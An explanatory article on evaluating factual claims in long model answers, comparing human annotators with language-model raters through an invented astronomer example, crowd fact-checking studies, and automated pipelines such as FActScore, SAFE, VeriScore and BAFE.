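# Comparing language-model raters with human annotators on factual claims

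## Claims, evidence and the two kinds of rater

Factuality evaluation measures how much of a text is supported by a body of evidence. Researchers apply it mostly to long answers from language models, such as biographies, which mix correct and incorrect statements. *DecMetrics* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which is to split the text into short statements, verify each one against an outside source, and combine the results into a judgment of the whole text.

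Either people or a language model can verify a claim, and the two often label the same statement differently. When they disagree, the model's label is often the wrong one, but when researchers go back to the evidence, they sometimes find that the human label was wrong. This matters because benchmarks (the fixed test sets on which researchers score models) often use human labels as the correct answers.

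### One sentence, three claims

Suppose a chatbot's biography of an astronomer contains this sentence: "Edith Parrow was born in Leeds, was director of the Carrick Observatory in the 1960s and married the composer Hugh Vane." (The people and the observatory are invented.) A rater who must give the whole sentence one label will have difficulty if one part is right and another is wrong. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) describes two solutions that other researchers had tried. One is to add a label for partial support, but this label is subjective enough that raters apply it differently. The other is to fail the sentence unless every part is supported, but then a biography with one error in each sentence scores zero, the same as one that is entirely made up.

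Min and colleagues changed the unit instead. They split the text into what they call atomic facts, short sentences that each convey one piece of information. "Claim" is the better word, since a good many of these facts are false. The Parrow sentence yields three claims:

1. Edith Parrow was born in Leeds.
2. Edith Parrow was director of the Carrick Observatory in the 1960s.
3. Edith Parrow married the composer Hugh Vane.

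Each claim repeats her name because it has to make sense on its own. *MaxIM* (2026) includes typical instructions for a model that splits text into claims: one fact per sentence, nouns in place of pronouns, nothing left out. Replacing pronouns is easy, but it isn't always enough. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues point out in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) that "George Harrison was 25 years old" still does not stand alone, because it lacks the date at which he was 25.

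Next comes the evidence source, which is the material a rater may use. For Parrow it is a single passage from a reference work:

> Edith Parrow (1921–1998) was a British astronomer. She was born in Leeds and joined the Carrick Observatory in 1954. From 1959 until she retired in 1970, she was deputy to its director, Owen Tate.

A human rater and a model rater each label the three claims from this passage.

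| Claim | Human label | Model label |
|---|---|---|
| Born in Leeds | supported | supported |
| Director in the 1960s | supported | unsupported |
| Married Hugh Vane | unsupported | unsupported |

The two raters differ on the second claim. The human rater noticed the right observatory, the right decade and the word "director", and didn't check further. But the last sentence of the passage shows that Parrow was the deputy, so the model is right. The model could as easily have made a mistake. If its training text had included a biography of Hugh Vane, it might have relied on that to label the marriage claim supported, although the rule was to use only the passage.

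The score is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims, so this sentence scores two thirds with the human labels and one third with the model's. Min and colleagues score a whole system by averaging that fraction over all its answers, excluding the questions it declines. They state three assumptions: whether the source supports a claim is beyond dispute, every claim has equal weight, and the source does not contradict itself. The second is false for Parrow, whose birthplace counts as much as a decade in charge of an observatory, but it is a tolerable simplification. The first is more worrying, because the two raters have just disagreed about a claim. The score also doesn't account for omissions, so an answer with only one safe claim gets full marks.

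The number of claims also depends on how finely the text is split. A stricter splitter would extract from the third claim a fourth, that Hugh Vane was a composer. The passage does not mention Vane, so the model's figure would fall from one third to one quarter even though the biography had not changed. *DecMetrics* warns of this effect. Two sets of labels are therefore comparable only if both raters worked from the same list of claims.

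### Who does the rating

Human raters are either crowd annotators or expert annotators. Researchers hire crowd annotators, who have no specialist training in the subject, through online marketplaces. Expert annotators know the subject or have close knowledge of the labelling rules. Experts are expensive and harder to find in large numbers, but some claims require them. For example, if a claim and its evidence use different names for the same drug, a rater who doesn't know the names are equivalent will label the claim unsupported even when the evidence supports it.

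Human annotation is expensive at scale. Min and colleagues paid freelancers 15 to 25 dollars an hour. An average biography contained 26 to 41 claims, so labelling each biography cost about 4 dollars. That is affordable for a few hundred biographies, but labelling the 6,500 they later scored would have cost about 26,000 dollars, and the expense recurs with every new model tested.

A model rater is a language model, with or without search, that assigns a label to each claim. It removes most of the cost of human annotation but may introduce a different pattern of error. Fifty tired annotators make many kinds of mistakes, some of which cancel out, whereas a single model that tends to accept plausible-sounding claims will do so across the whole data set.

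The two kinds of rater are also not fully separate. The people who split the biographies into claims for Min and colleagues started from a language model's draft, which they could accept or revise. A "human" label may well apply to a claim that a model worded.

### What the labels mean

A claim is *supported* if the evidence source backs it, even in different words. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a passage that includes George Harrison's date of birth, in February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, in November 1968. The passage supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out, although the number 25 doesn't appear in it. The labelling rules have to specify how much of this reasoning a rater may do. If they don't, even careful raters can disagree.

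In a two-way scheme, *unsupported* covers everything else, which includes two different situations. The passage on Parrow *contradicts* the claim that she was director, because it names another person in the post. There is *not enough evidence* to judge the claim about her marriage, because the passage contains nothing for or against it. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a large collection of claims for checking against Wikipedia, labels the first kind "refuted" and the second "not enough info".

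Annotators need to distinguish carefully between a refuted claim and one without enough evidence. Thorne and colleagues advised their annotators that a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can hold two citizenships. Without more explicit evidence, such as a report that Canada had refused her citizenship, the label should be "not enough info". An annotator who reasons the way people do in conversation will treat the sentence as a refutation, which is wrong under that data set's rules.

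*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a set of real claims from fact-checking organisations, adds a label for conflicting evidence and cherry-picking. The label applies when sources disagree or when a claim is technically true but misleads by omission.

Min and colleagues use a different kind of label, *irrelevant*, for claims that clearly have nothing to do with the prompt, and their annotators do not check these claims. If the chatbot had added that Leeds lies on the River Aire, the claim would be true but irrelevant to a biography of Parrow. A remark about the telescope she ordered as director might also be labelled irrelevant, because it depends on a directorship that never existed. Whether to count irrelevant claims against the text is a choice that affects its score. The percentages Min and colleagues publish add up only if these claims stay in the denominator, where they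 lower the score exactly as unsupported claims do.

Researchers often merge the finer labels back into two. *TRUE* (2022), which converts several data sets to one format, counts the supported claims from *FEVER* as consistent with the evidence and all the rest as inconsistent. The instructions in *CLATTER* (2025) amount to the same rule for a claim with several parts, which is not supported if the document contradicts or is neutral on any part. Merging labels makes raters appear to agree more. If a human marks the directorship "refuted" and a model marks it "not enough info", they disagree under three labels but agree under two. An agreement figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many labels the raters could choose from.

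### True, and supported by this source

If a marriage register shows that Edith Parrow and Hugh Vane married in 1950, the third claim is true. Its correct label is still "unsupported", because the raters were given the passage, which has no information about this.

In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) describe a news article about the Conservative candidate for mayor of London that did not mention the year of the election. A model's summary of the article correctly added that it was 2016. They call this a factual hallucination, meaning correct information that the document does not contain. They note that researchers have no consensus on whether a summary may include such information.

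The technical terms for this distinction are *faithfulness*, which is consistency with a given source, and *factuality*, which is consistency with knowledge of the world. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) still distinguishes them this way. But the *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that some researchers treat the source itself as the fact, which makes the two terms equivalent. A paper with "factuality" in its title may therefore have measured only whether a source supports the claims.

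A claim can also be supported but false. If the reference work is mistaken and Parrow came from Bradford, the first claim is false, but a rater who labels it supported has still rated it correctly. Rashkin and colleagues test for support by putting "According to", the source and a comma in front of the claim and asking whether a listener would accept the result. "According to the passage, Edith Parrow was born in Leeds" is true wherever she was born. The quality of the source needs a separate assessment.

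Readers of a biography want the truth, but a rater can only check claims against sources. Min and colleagues argue that a label should depend on a source that the people who use the text consider reliable, and they chose Wikipedia for biographies. Every label is therefore relative to a source and a date. The annotators for *FEVER* worked with Wikipedia as it stood in June 2017, and those for *AVeriTeC* had a search tool restricted to pages from before the claim appeared.

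If the human rater gets the passage on Parrow and the model gets a search engine, the model may find the marriage register and label the third claim supported, while the human labels it unsupported. This would count as a disagreement in the comparison, even though each label is correct for the evidence behind it.

### Agreement, correctness and ranking

People discussing model raters tend to confuse three questions, and can easily mistake a good answer to one for an answer to another.

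In the example, the two raters give the same label to two claims out of three, so their agreement rate is two-thirds. Kappa corrects this rate for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A researcher can compute both figures from the labels alone, without reading the evidence, which makes them convenient but also means they cannot show which rater is right.

When the raters disagree, someone has to check the passage again to decide whether either is right. Deciding a disputed label this way is called adjudication. A reference label is the label that a benchmark treats as correct when it scores a model. If a benchmark had used the human label for Parrow's directorship as its reference label without adjudication, it would have counted the model's correct answer as an error.

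High agreement between annotators does not guarantee correct labels. A second annotator who skims the passage in the same way will also miss the word "deputy", and the two will agree on a wrong label. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, compare annotators to witnesses of an event, who may share a prejudice and both be mistaken. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, says consistency is not sufficient for correct labels but is necessary, because there is no reason to trust any result of a labelling process that gives different results each time. The same caution applies to close agreement between a model and people. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, compare model judges with human votes on which of two answers is better. They observe that closer agreement shows similar preferences and does not show that the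 verdicts are more correct.

People running an evaluation often care about whether the scores put systems in the right order. This question has a long history in research on search engines, where assessors judge whether a document is relevant to a query. Voorhees, in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, holds that a test collection is useful only if it reliably ranks search methods by their true effectiveness. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) accordingly lists two separate tests for a model judge, one on individual labels and one on the ranking of systems.

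A rater that labels more claims correctly can still rank two chatbots in the wrong order. In an invented example, chatbots A and B each produce 100 claims, and the evidence supports 80 of A's and 70 of B's. One rater wrongly rejects a fifth of the supported claims from each chatbot. It counts 64 supported claims for A and 56 for B, so it ranks them correctly even though 30 of its 200 labels are wrong. A second rater gets only 12 labels wrong, but all 12 are supported claims of A's that it rejects, perhaps because A phrases things in an unusual way. It counts 68 supported claims for A and 70 for B, so it wrongly ranks B first.

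Errors can also cancel. If a rater wrongly accepts ten claims and wrongly rejects ten others, the score is correct even though twenty labels are wrong. This is harmless if the scores are used only for ranking, but it is a serious problem for someone who wants to find and correct the false statements.

A ranking can tolerate more rater error when the systems are further apart. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* notes that a high correlation between two rankings is easier to reach with a large and varied set of systems, but practitioners often want to compare a few strong systems or two versions of the same one. In the example, the second rater reversed the result because B was at 70, and would not have changed the ranking if B had been at 40.

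## Collecting human labels

The Parrow example had one human rater, one passage and three claims, but a real project may have thousands of claims. Before labelling starts, researchers have to decide whom to hire, what evidence the raters may use, how many people will rate each claim, how to combine their votes, and how to catch careless raters.

These decisions all draw on the same budget. Min and colleagues paid 4 dollars a biography, or between 10 and 15 cents a label. Ten raters per claim would have cost about 40 dollars a biography, so a fixed budget buys either many claims with one label each or far fewer claims with several. The evidence rule also affects the price. One encyclopaedia page can settle most of the claims in a biography, but a rater who may search the whole web has to start a new search for each claim. Two raters searching the web may also read different pages.

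### The FActScore biographies

Min and colleagues collected their human labels in 2023. They began with 183 people who had a Wikipedia page, sampled evenly from 20 groups that combined five levels of fame with four regions of the world. Obscure people were therefore as well represented as famous ones, which matters because ChatGPT scored 80% on the best-known people and 16% on the least-known.

InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, a system that could search the web, each wrote a biography of every person. InstructGPT also drafted the lists of claims, and annotators corrected them, splitting claims in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%.

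A different group of people assigned the labels, using English Wikipedia as evidence. They were freelancers from Upwork who listed fact-checking as their expertise, and each had to pass a two-hour qualification test. These raters fall between crowd and expert annotators, since they knew the rules well but had no special knowledge of the people in the biographies.

Each job consisted of the three biographies of one person. This saved time and probably made the comparison between systems fairer, because a strict rater was equally strict with all three.

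Two freelancers rated 10% of the jobs. They gave the same label to 96% of InstructGPT's claims, 90% of ChatGPT's and 88% of PerplexityAI's. The other 90% of the data had only one rater, whose label became the reference label.

Researchers still use these labels. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) compared four newer model raters with them and counted any distance from the human score as the model's error, so the freelancers' mistakes from 2023 still affect the results of newer models.

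### What the re-checks found

Min and colleagues sorted the claims on which two freelancers had disagreed by the cause of the disagreement. They judged about 70% to be debatable. For example, it is debatable whether Gerhard Fischer was an inventor, because Wikipedia's article on him has "inventor" in its title, but the metal detector he patented had already existed for decades. Whether Chadwick Boseman was a producer depends on whether one music video counts. In other cases, the text made a claim very likely without stating it, or the claim was a matter of opinion.

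Another 21% were plain mistakes. The rest came from inconsistencies within Wikipedia and from confusion between people with similar names. Min and colleagues do not say how many disagreements they sorted, but all their percentages match whole numbers of cases out of 19, so the 21% may be just four claims.

On average, the freelancers disagreed on 9% of claims. If a fifth of those disagreements were mistakes, the second rater exposed a mistake in about 2% of the claims. This figure excludes mistakes that both raters made.

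Min and colleagues also examined two samples of 30 claims. They used the first to test how much Wikipedia leaves out. They took claims that Wikipedia didn't support from ChatGPT's biographies of little-known people, searched the whole web, and found support for three. One was the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere, which was in Google Books but not in Wikipedia. Like Parrow's marriage, these three claims are true but unsupported by Wikipedia, so their labels are correct.

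The second sample was meant to explain why PerplexityAI scored only 71.5% even though it could search. Of 30 claims that freelancers had labelled "not supported", three had the wrong label, typically because the evidence was on a different page. For example, Wikipedia's article on the newspaper *Românul* names Zamfir Arbore among its staff, but the article on Arbore doesn't mention the paper.

Three out of 30 is 10%, but because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 27%. Roughly an eighth of the claims in PerplexityAI's answers had the "not supported" label, so correcting the wrong labels would raise its score by about one point, with a range from a quarter of a point to just over three.

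The sample also covers only one kind of error. Min and colleagues did not draw a similar sample of "supported" labels, where a rater who accepts plausible claims too easily would make mistakes. Correcting those mistakes would lower the score. The 30 claims show that the human data contains wrong labels, but they cannot be used to estimate the error rate for the whole data set or for the other two systems.

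### Crowds against professional fact-checkers

Public statements are harder to check than biographies. Several research groups have asked crowd annotators to judge such statements and compared their judgments with verdicts from PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation with a six-level scale from "pants on fire" to "true". The annotators look for their own evidence and judge whether the statement is true, which is a broader question than whether one source supports it.

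Studies conflict on how accurately crowds judge factual statements. La Barbera, Maddalena and colleagues (2024), in *Crowdsourced Fact-checking*, merged the six levels into true and false, so guessing would be right about half the time. On that measure, crowds were right on 57% of statements in an earlier study by Soprano and colleagues and 58% in one by Draws and colleagues. La Barbera and colleagues revised the task and ran it again with new statements, and the crowd was right on 82%.

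La Barbera and colleagues changed many things at once. They recruited on Prolific, a marketplace with a better reputation for data quality than Amazon Mechanical Turk, and paid more. The earlier studies had used Mechanical Turk, a large marketplace for small online tasks, where workers have also shown very low agreement on whether summaries are consistent with their sources.

They also cut the workload. Workers in the earlier studies had answered several questionnaires and then made 99 judgments on 11 statements, with the statement, the search engine and the rating scales all on one screen. The new version had eight statements and clearer wording, and it showed workers one step at a time. Its statements dated from 2022, whereas the older ones went back as far as 2007 and many of their links to evidence no longer worked.

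La Barbera and colleagues acknowledged that they did not test which change mattered. The choice of marketplace cannot be the whole explanation, because a 2020 study by some of the same researchers reached 84% with Mechanical Turk workers. My best guess is the workload, but no experiment has separated its effect from those of the other changes.

Accuracy also depends on how fine a judgment the researchers ask for. *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (Roitero, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reused most of this design with five workers per statement. When workers had full web pages as evidence, their most common rating matched PolitiFact's exact level for only 42% of statements. Merging the published counts into true and false raises the match rate to 79%.

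In those merged counts, the crowd accepted 19 of the 60 false statements but rejected only 6 of the 60 true ones. Draws and colleagues had also found that workers tend to overrate truthfulness. In a factuality benchmark, this tendency would lead workers to label some unsupported claims "supported".

### Combining the votes

With a six-level scale, researchers can combine ratings by taking the mean, the median or the most common rating. In the full-page data of Roitero and colleagues, the most common rating was exactly right more often than the mean (42% against 33%), but the mean had the smaller squared error. Averaging pulls ratings towards the middle of the scale, so it rarely produces large errors or exact matches. No statement had a mean rating of "pants on fire", although 20 belonged there. La Barbera and colleagues, with ten workers per statement, found no significant difference in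 error between the three methods.

With two labels and an odd number of raters, the median and the majority vote are the same. The main alternative is a veto, where a claim counts as unsupported if any rater labels it that way. Using a veto can change a score greatly.

Suppose 80 of 100 claims are supported. Each rater wrongly accepts 20% of the unsupported claims and wrongly rejects 10% of the supported ones, and the raters err independently. If a rater's chance of error on a claim is *e*, a majority of three is wrong with probability 3*e*²(1 − *e*) + *e*³. Under the veto, an unsupported claim is accepted only if all three raters accept it, which has probability *e*³. A supported claim is rejected if any rater rejects it, which has probability 1 − (1 − *e*)³.

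| Rule | Unsupported claims accepted | Supported claims rejected | Score (correct value: 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 20% | 10% | 76 |
| Majority of three | 10.4% | 2.8% | 79.8 |
| Veto by any of three | 0.8% | 27.1% | 58.5 |

The veto finds nearly every unsupported claim, but it lowers the score by more than 20 points, and each additional rater lowers the score further. It is a sensible way to choose claims for a second look, but it produces bad reference labels.

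Evidence on how many raters are enough is mixed. When La Barbera and colleagues drew random subsets of their ten workers, agreement with PolitiFact rose with the number of workers and levelled off at eight to ten. In a similar test with one to four workers, Roitero and colleagues found only a slight, statistically non-significant improvement in accuracy. The two teams used different measures, so these results don't strictly contradict each other.

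The calculation above assumes independent mistakes, so a majority vote won't help if all three raters miss the word "deputy".

### Simulated crowds

In *Assessing the Potential of Generative Agents in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking*, Costabile, Orlando and colleagues (2025) repeated the La Barbera protocol with language models in place of people. They created 50 simulated workers and gave them ages, political views and other traits in proportions close to those of the human crowd. Ten of them judged each of 70 statements from 2022, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

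On the two-level scale, a crowd run on Llama 3.1 8B got 67 of the 70 right. Mistral 7B got 63, and Gemma 2 9B got 62, the same as the human crowd. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, so the figures don't indicate how current models would perform.

Costabile and colleagues conclude that simulated crowds outperform human ones, but the evidence is thin. Llama judged only five more statements correctly than the human crowd did. Even if it corrected five human errors and made no new ones, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

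The simulated workers chose from web pages that the human workers had already found, and they read summaries that a larger model, GPT-4o, had written after being given the statement. The experiment therefore compares people who searched for evidence with models that received it. PolitiFact's verdicts had been online since 2022, so they may also have been in the models' training text.

The more useful result is that the simulated workers' judgments were not very independent, so ten workers behaved much like one asked ten times. Averaging ten human judgments raised accuracy from about 72% to 89%. Averaging raised Llama's accuracy only from about 93% to 96%, and Gemma's stayed at about 88%. The ages and politics assigned to the simulated workers made no significant difference to accuracy.

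Combining people with models may give more independent judgements than adding copies of one model. Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Fact-Checking*, summarise an experiment with older language models trained for the task. The models judged about 70% of statements correctly, the crowd 82%, and the best combination of the two 87.5%. The models did better in the middle of the scale and people did better at the extremes, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes.

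### How human raters go wrong

Human raters also tend to read as little as possible. In the 2025 experiment with full pages and summaries, Roitero and colleagues found that workers with full pages opened exactly one link per statement in about 87% of cases, and equally often went no further than the first link in the list. A rater who does this will miss evidence on a second page, as happened with Zamfir Arbore.

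Workers in that experiment spent a little under two and a half minutes on each statement when given full web pages. Those given short summaries instead were faster and no less accurate. Roitero and colleagues take this as a sign that the summaries kept the important information. It could also mean that many workers given full pages only skimmed them.

Raters also rely on what they already believe. When the same workers were given full pages, they reported giving their initial opinion at least as much weight as the evidence in 36% of judgments. The real share may be higher, since some workers may not have admitted this. La Barbera and colleagues chose recent statements partly so that fewer workers would know the answers in advance.

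The usual quality checks catch only the worst work. Researchers mix in gold questions, which have known answers, and reject workers who get them wrong. Roitero and colleagues used one clearly true and one clearly false statement, and required workers to spend at least three seconds on each statement. A worker could pass both checks without reading any evidence. Harder gold questions would catch more workers who skim, but someone has to be sure of the answers, and specialists also make mistakes.

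A newer problem is that workers may use a language model to answer. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a short opinion survey in July and August 2025 and recorded typing, pasting and switching between browser tabs. They suspected model use by under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk, with about 50 people in each group. Every participant had an approval rating above 98%, so this common hiring filter had not kept model users out. The researchers could not confirm who had used a model, so the percentages are estimates based on behaviour.

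Countermeasures had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked a group on Prolific not to use AI, they detected no use, but only a handful had used it without the request. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced the quality of the data.

In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowds, 44 had noticed model-written responses. The most common signs were a recognisable style and suspiciously fast work. Six of the 44 kept the suspect answers in their data without marking them.

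Both studies are about written answers, and neither measured whether annotators use models to label claims. A label is a single click, so it has no writing style that could reveal model use. Tab switching is weak evidence, because an honest rater also has to leave the page to read Wikipedia. Gold questions don't detect model use when the model can answer them correctly.

If a worker pastes a claim into a chatbot and submits its answer, the data set records a model's judgment as a human label. Comparing that label with a model rater's then measures agreement between two models. Requiring each rater to copy out the source sentence that settles the claim is a partial safeguard. A worker can get that sentence from a chatbot too, but a second person can check it against the source.

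## Producing labels with a language model

Researchers can openly use a model to label claims, with fixed instructions and a fixed source of evidence, so that others can inspect how each label was produced. A crowd worker who pastes claims into a chatbot, by contrast, hides where the labels come from. Researchers usually build a program that extracts claims from a text, rewrites each one to make sense on its own, sometimes drops the irrelevant ones, looks for evidence, and gets a verdict from a model. A mistake in an early step carries through to the end, so the final label can be wrong even if the model interprets the evidence correctly.

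The automatic version of FActScore (Min et al., 2023) checks claims against Wikipedia only. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) runs several web searches for each claim. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) introduced BAFE, which tries Wikipedia first and searches the web only for claims that Wikipedia does not support. VERISCORE (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) also relies on web search but extracts claims differently.

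### Extracting the claims

FActScore's program cuts the text into sentences, and a language model splits each sentence into claims. The prompt includes worked examples that the program chooses for their similarity to the sentence. SAFE reuses this prompt almost unchanged, although the prompt was designed for biographies.

On other kinds of text, the prompt produces some claims that nobody can check and others that are trivial. Song and colleagues ran SAFE's extraction on eight types of text and got "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number". A rater will find no support for the first and count it against the text, but will count the second in the text's favour. The extraction also split one remark about a museum into four claims: Longwood House is a place, it is a Napoleonic museum, it is one of the best, and it is one of the best in the world. A text can get credit several times for one piece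 of information this way.

VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims that describe a single event or state. Three annotators preferred its claim lists to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons. This is not surprising, because their instructions were to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore was designed to produce.

VeriScore still makes mistakes when extracting claims. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) used it in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* to test five methods of training a model to be more factual. Some of the extracted claims were just song titles, and these were all labelled supported. When the researchers ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

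Some statements can't be split without losing their meaning. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's championship victory "solidified" his reputation as a martial artist. A rater can confirm both the victory and the reputation without confirming that the victory strengthened the reputation.

A splitter can also leave a claim out, and then no rater sees it. *GANDR* (2026), which presents an audit tool for legal answers, acknowledges this problem in its human check. Two law-trained annotators labelled claims from the tool's list, so they could not detect claims that the splitter had dropped. The same problem arises whenever people validate a rater by labelling only claims that a program has extracted.

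### Rewriting and filtering them

FActScore leaves pronouns in the claims it extracts. For example, it extracted "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. The pronoun does little harm if the program then looks only at Flaherty's Wikipedia article. SAFE uses web searches, which need names, so it has a model rewrite each claim to replace vague references with specific ones.

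The rewriting can introduce errors. Suppose a biography of Edith Parrow mentions two observatories and then says she joined "the observatory" in 1954. If the model fills in the wrong name, the search will find no support, and the program will label a correct statement unsupported. VeriScore rewrites claims as it extracts them. It gives its model up to three sentences before the one being split and one after, which usually shows what a pronoun refers to.

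Another solution is to show the whole answer to the model that gives the verdict. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models, and the four small open ones judged claims much worse. One of them, LLM-jp-4, labelled 54% of claims supported when it had only the claim, its date and the relevant passage. When the researchers added the question and the full answer, it labelled 93% supported, even though it was instructed to use the answer only to resolve references. The two commercial models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, were much less affected.

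SAFE next uses a model to classify each claim as relevant or irrelevant to the question, and removes those classified as irrelevant. Song and colleagues applied this step to five texts containing 211 claims. It removed 11% of them, and 58% of the removed claims (apparently 14 of 24) were relevant. For example, it removed the construction dates of a Sicilian castle from an answer about what castles looked like. Removing a claim lowers the score if the claim is supported and raises it if the claim is unsupported.

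BAFE has no relevance check. Zhao and colleagues saw no completely irrelevant statements in the answers they examined. Amatya and colleagues, however, found supported but irrelevant claims in about two fifths of long answers, all from versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Many of their examples are biographies of obscure people. Asked to write about the garden designer Diego Suarez, one version wrote that it had no information and then described what garden designers do. General statements like these are easy to support, and the answer received a factuality reward of 0.93, out of a maximum of just under 1.

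Filtering out such claims lowered the share of supported claims by 4 to 15 percentage points, but the filter removed too many claims. When two annotators agreed on a claim's relevance, they confirmed 99% of the filter's decisions to keep a claim and only 55% of its decisions to remove one.

### Finding evidence and reaching a verdict

For each claim, FActScore retrieves the five Wikipedia passages that best match the topic and the claim, but Zhao and colleagues point out that it relies on a single page. For example, Flaherty's article doesn't name the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, so FActScore labels a correct claim about the director unsupported, even though the film's own article would confirm it. The freelancers who rated Zamfir Arbore's biography made the same kind of mistake.

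SAFE prompts a model to write a search query, sends it to Google, and repeats this five times by default. It keeps the top three snippets from each search, the short extracts a search engine displays under its links. VeriScore uses the claim itself as the query and keeps the titles and snippets of up to ten results.

A snippet may omit the sentence that matters. Song and colleagues tested whether reading whole pages would help, using 15 claims that annotators had been unable to settle from snippets. The full pages settled only one, that Google's software framework Angular supports a programming technique called dependency injection. The snippets hadn't mentioned that Google maintains Angular, but a notice at the bottom of the page did. Two claims were too vague to check. Further searching on the other 12 produced only weak evidence against one of them. The sample is small, but it suggests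 that reading full pages would still leave many such claims unsettled.

FActScore's program gives a model the passages and the claim, followed by "True or False?", and labels the claim with whichever of those two words appears first in the reply. This works when the model answers in one word, but a model that reasons in writing may use "true" before it reaches the opposite conclusion, and the program would then record the wrong label.

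One version of FActScore adds a second test, which hides the words of the claim one at a time and estimates how likely each word is given the evidence. This version accepts a claim only if it passes both tests, so it rejects more supported claims than the first test alone would, as the veto does among human raters.

Changing the model that gives the verdict can change a score greatly. In Lage and Ostermann's comparison, InstructGPT's biographies scored 42.5% with human labels, 42.8% with Qwen, 45.3% with Llama 3.1, 48.8% with Gemma and 67.1% with OLMo. Qwen was closest to the human score there, but on PerplexityAI's biographies it gave 52.6%, compared with 71.5% from human labels. All four models still ranked the three systems that wrote the biographies in the same order as the human labels did.

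VeriScore labels each claim "supported" or "unsupported", and "unsupported" almost always means that the search results were inconclusive. Of the 320 claims that Song and colleagues had people label using search results, 55% were supported, 42% were inconclusive and under 3% were contradicted.

### Three designs on the same claims

Zhao and colleagues compared FActScore, SAFE and BAFE on 786 claims from 18 biographies written by Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Three university students, who could use the whole internet, labelled every claim independently, and their majority vote became the reference label. All three agreed on 685 claims.

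| Program | Evidence | Match with majority | Cost per biography | Time per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Wikipedia | 69.97% | $0.02 | under 1 minute |
| SAFE | five web searches per claim | 84.48% | $0.49 | 29 minutes |
| BAFE | Wikipedia, then one web search | 89.31% | $0.07 | 7 minutes |

FActScore's result is hard to compare with the others because the students could use any website, while the program could use only Wikipedia. In some of the 236 mismatches, the program's label was probably correct for the evidence it had, as with Parrow's marriage.

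SAFE and BAFE both had web access, so the comparison between them is fairer. BAFE matched the majority on 38 more claims than SAFE. It cost about a seventh as much, partly because claims that pass the Wikipedia check need no web search. The people who designed BAFE also ran the test, and all the claims came from 18 texts of one type, so the size of its advantage on other material is uncertain.

Zhao and colleagues describe two claims that SAFE got wrong and BAFE got right. The first is that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla appeared in numerous plays throughout his career. SAFE's searches returned snippets that described him as an actor and theatre director and listed his films, but none mentioned his plays. Some carried the note "Missing: career plays", which Google adds when a page lacks some of the search words. The note is not evidence about Gasalla, but Zhao and colleagues think it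 made an error more likely. SAFE labelled the claim unsupported. BAFE retrieved his Wikipedia article, which describes his stage work from 1964 onwards, and accepted the claim.

The second claim is that the film *City of God* was nominated for four Academy Awards. SAFE's searches kept returning the same snippet, which read "75 wins & 50 nominations. Academy Awards, USA". The 50 nominations were for awards of every kind, but SAFE counted them all as Academy Award nominations and rejected the claim. BAFE's single search returned five different pages, including a Wikipedia extract that mentioned four nominations.

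Wikipedia's longer text helped with Gasalla, but in the *City of God* case BAFE also used search snippets. BAFE succeeded there because its results came from different pages, while SAFE's repeated searches returned the same text. BAFE also kept the page titles and removed the "Missing" notes, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of its advantage came from consulting Wikipedia first.

BAFE accepts a claim if either Wikipedia or the web search seems to support it. This gives it two chances to accept a false claim, a weakness that neither case shows. If each check wrongly accepted 10% of unsupported claims, and the errors were independent, the two together would accept 19%. This could noticeably raise the score of a text full of invented details, but it matters little for a mostly correct text, which contains few unsupported claims.

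### Why "unsupported" is the less reliable label

SAFE wrongly labelled both claims unsupported. Amatya and colleagues found the same tendency when they audited VeriScore's labels in 2026. They drew 300 claims, half of which VeriScore had accepted, from answers by the original Llama model and the five retrained versions. Two of the researchers labelled the claims independently, without seeing VeriScore's labels. They saw each claim in context with up to ten search results and could answer "supported", "not supported" or "cannot tell", with the last two counted as unsupported.

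The annotators agreed with one another on the labels of 203 claims. Among these, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones, for an overall match of 84%. These percentages imply that they disagreed with roughly 28 of about 80 "unsupported" verdicts, and only three or four of about 120 "supported" ones.

Failed retrieval could produce this asymmetry because it causes errors in one direction. If a search misses the page that backs a claim, the program wrongly labels the claim unsupported, but if no such page exists, finding nothing leads to the correct label. The program wrongly accepts a claim only if it finds text that appears to back it, such as a page about another person with the same name, and misreads it.

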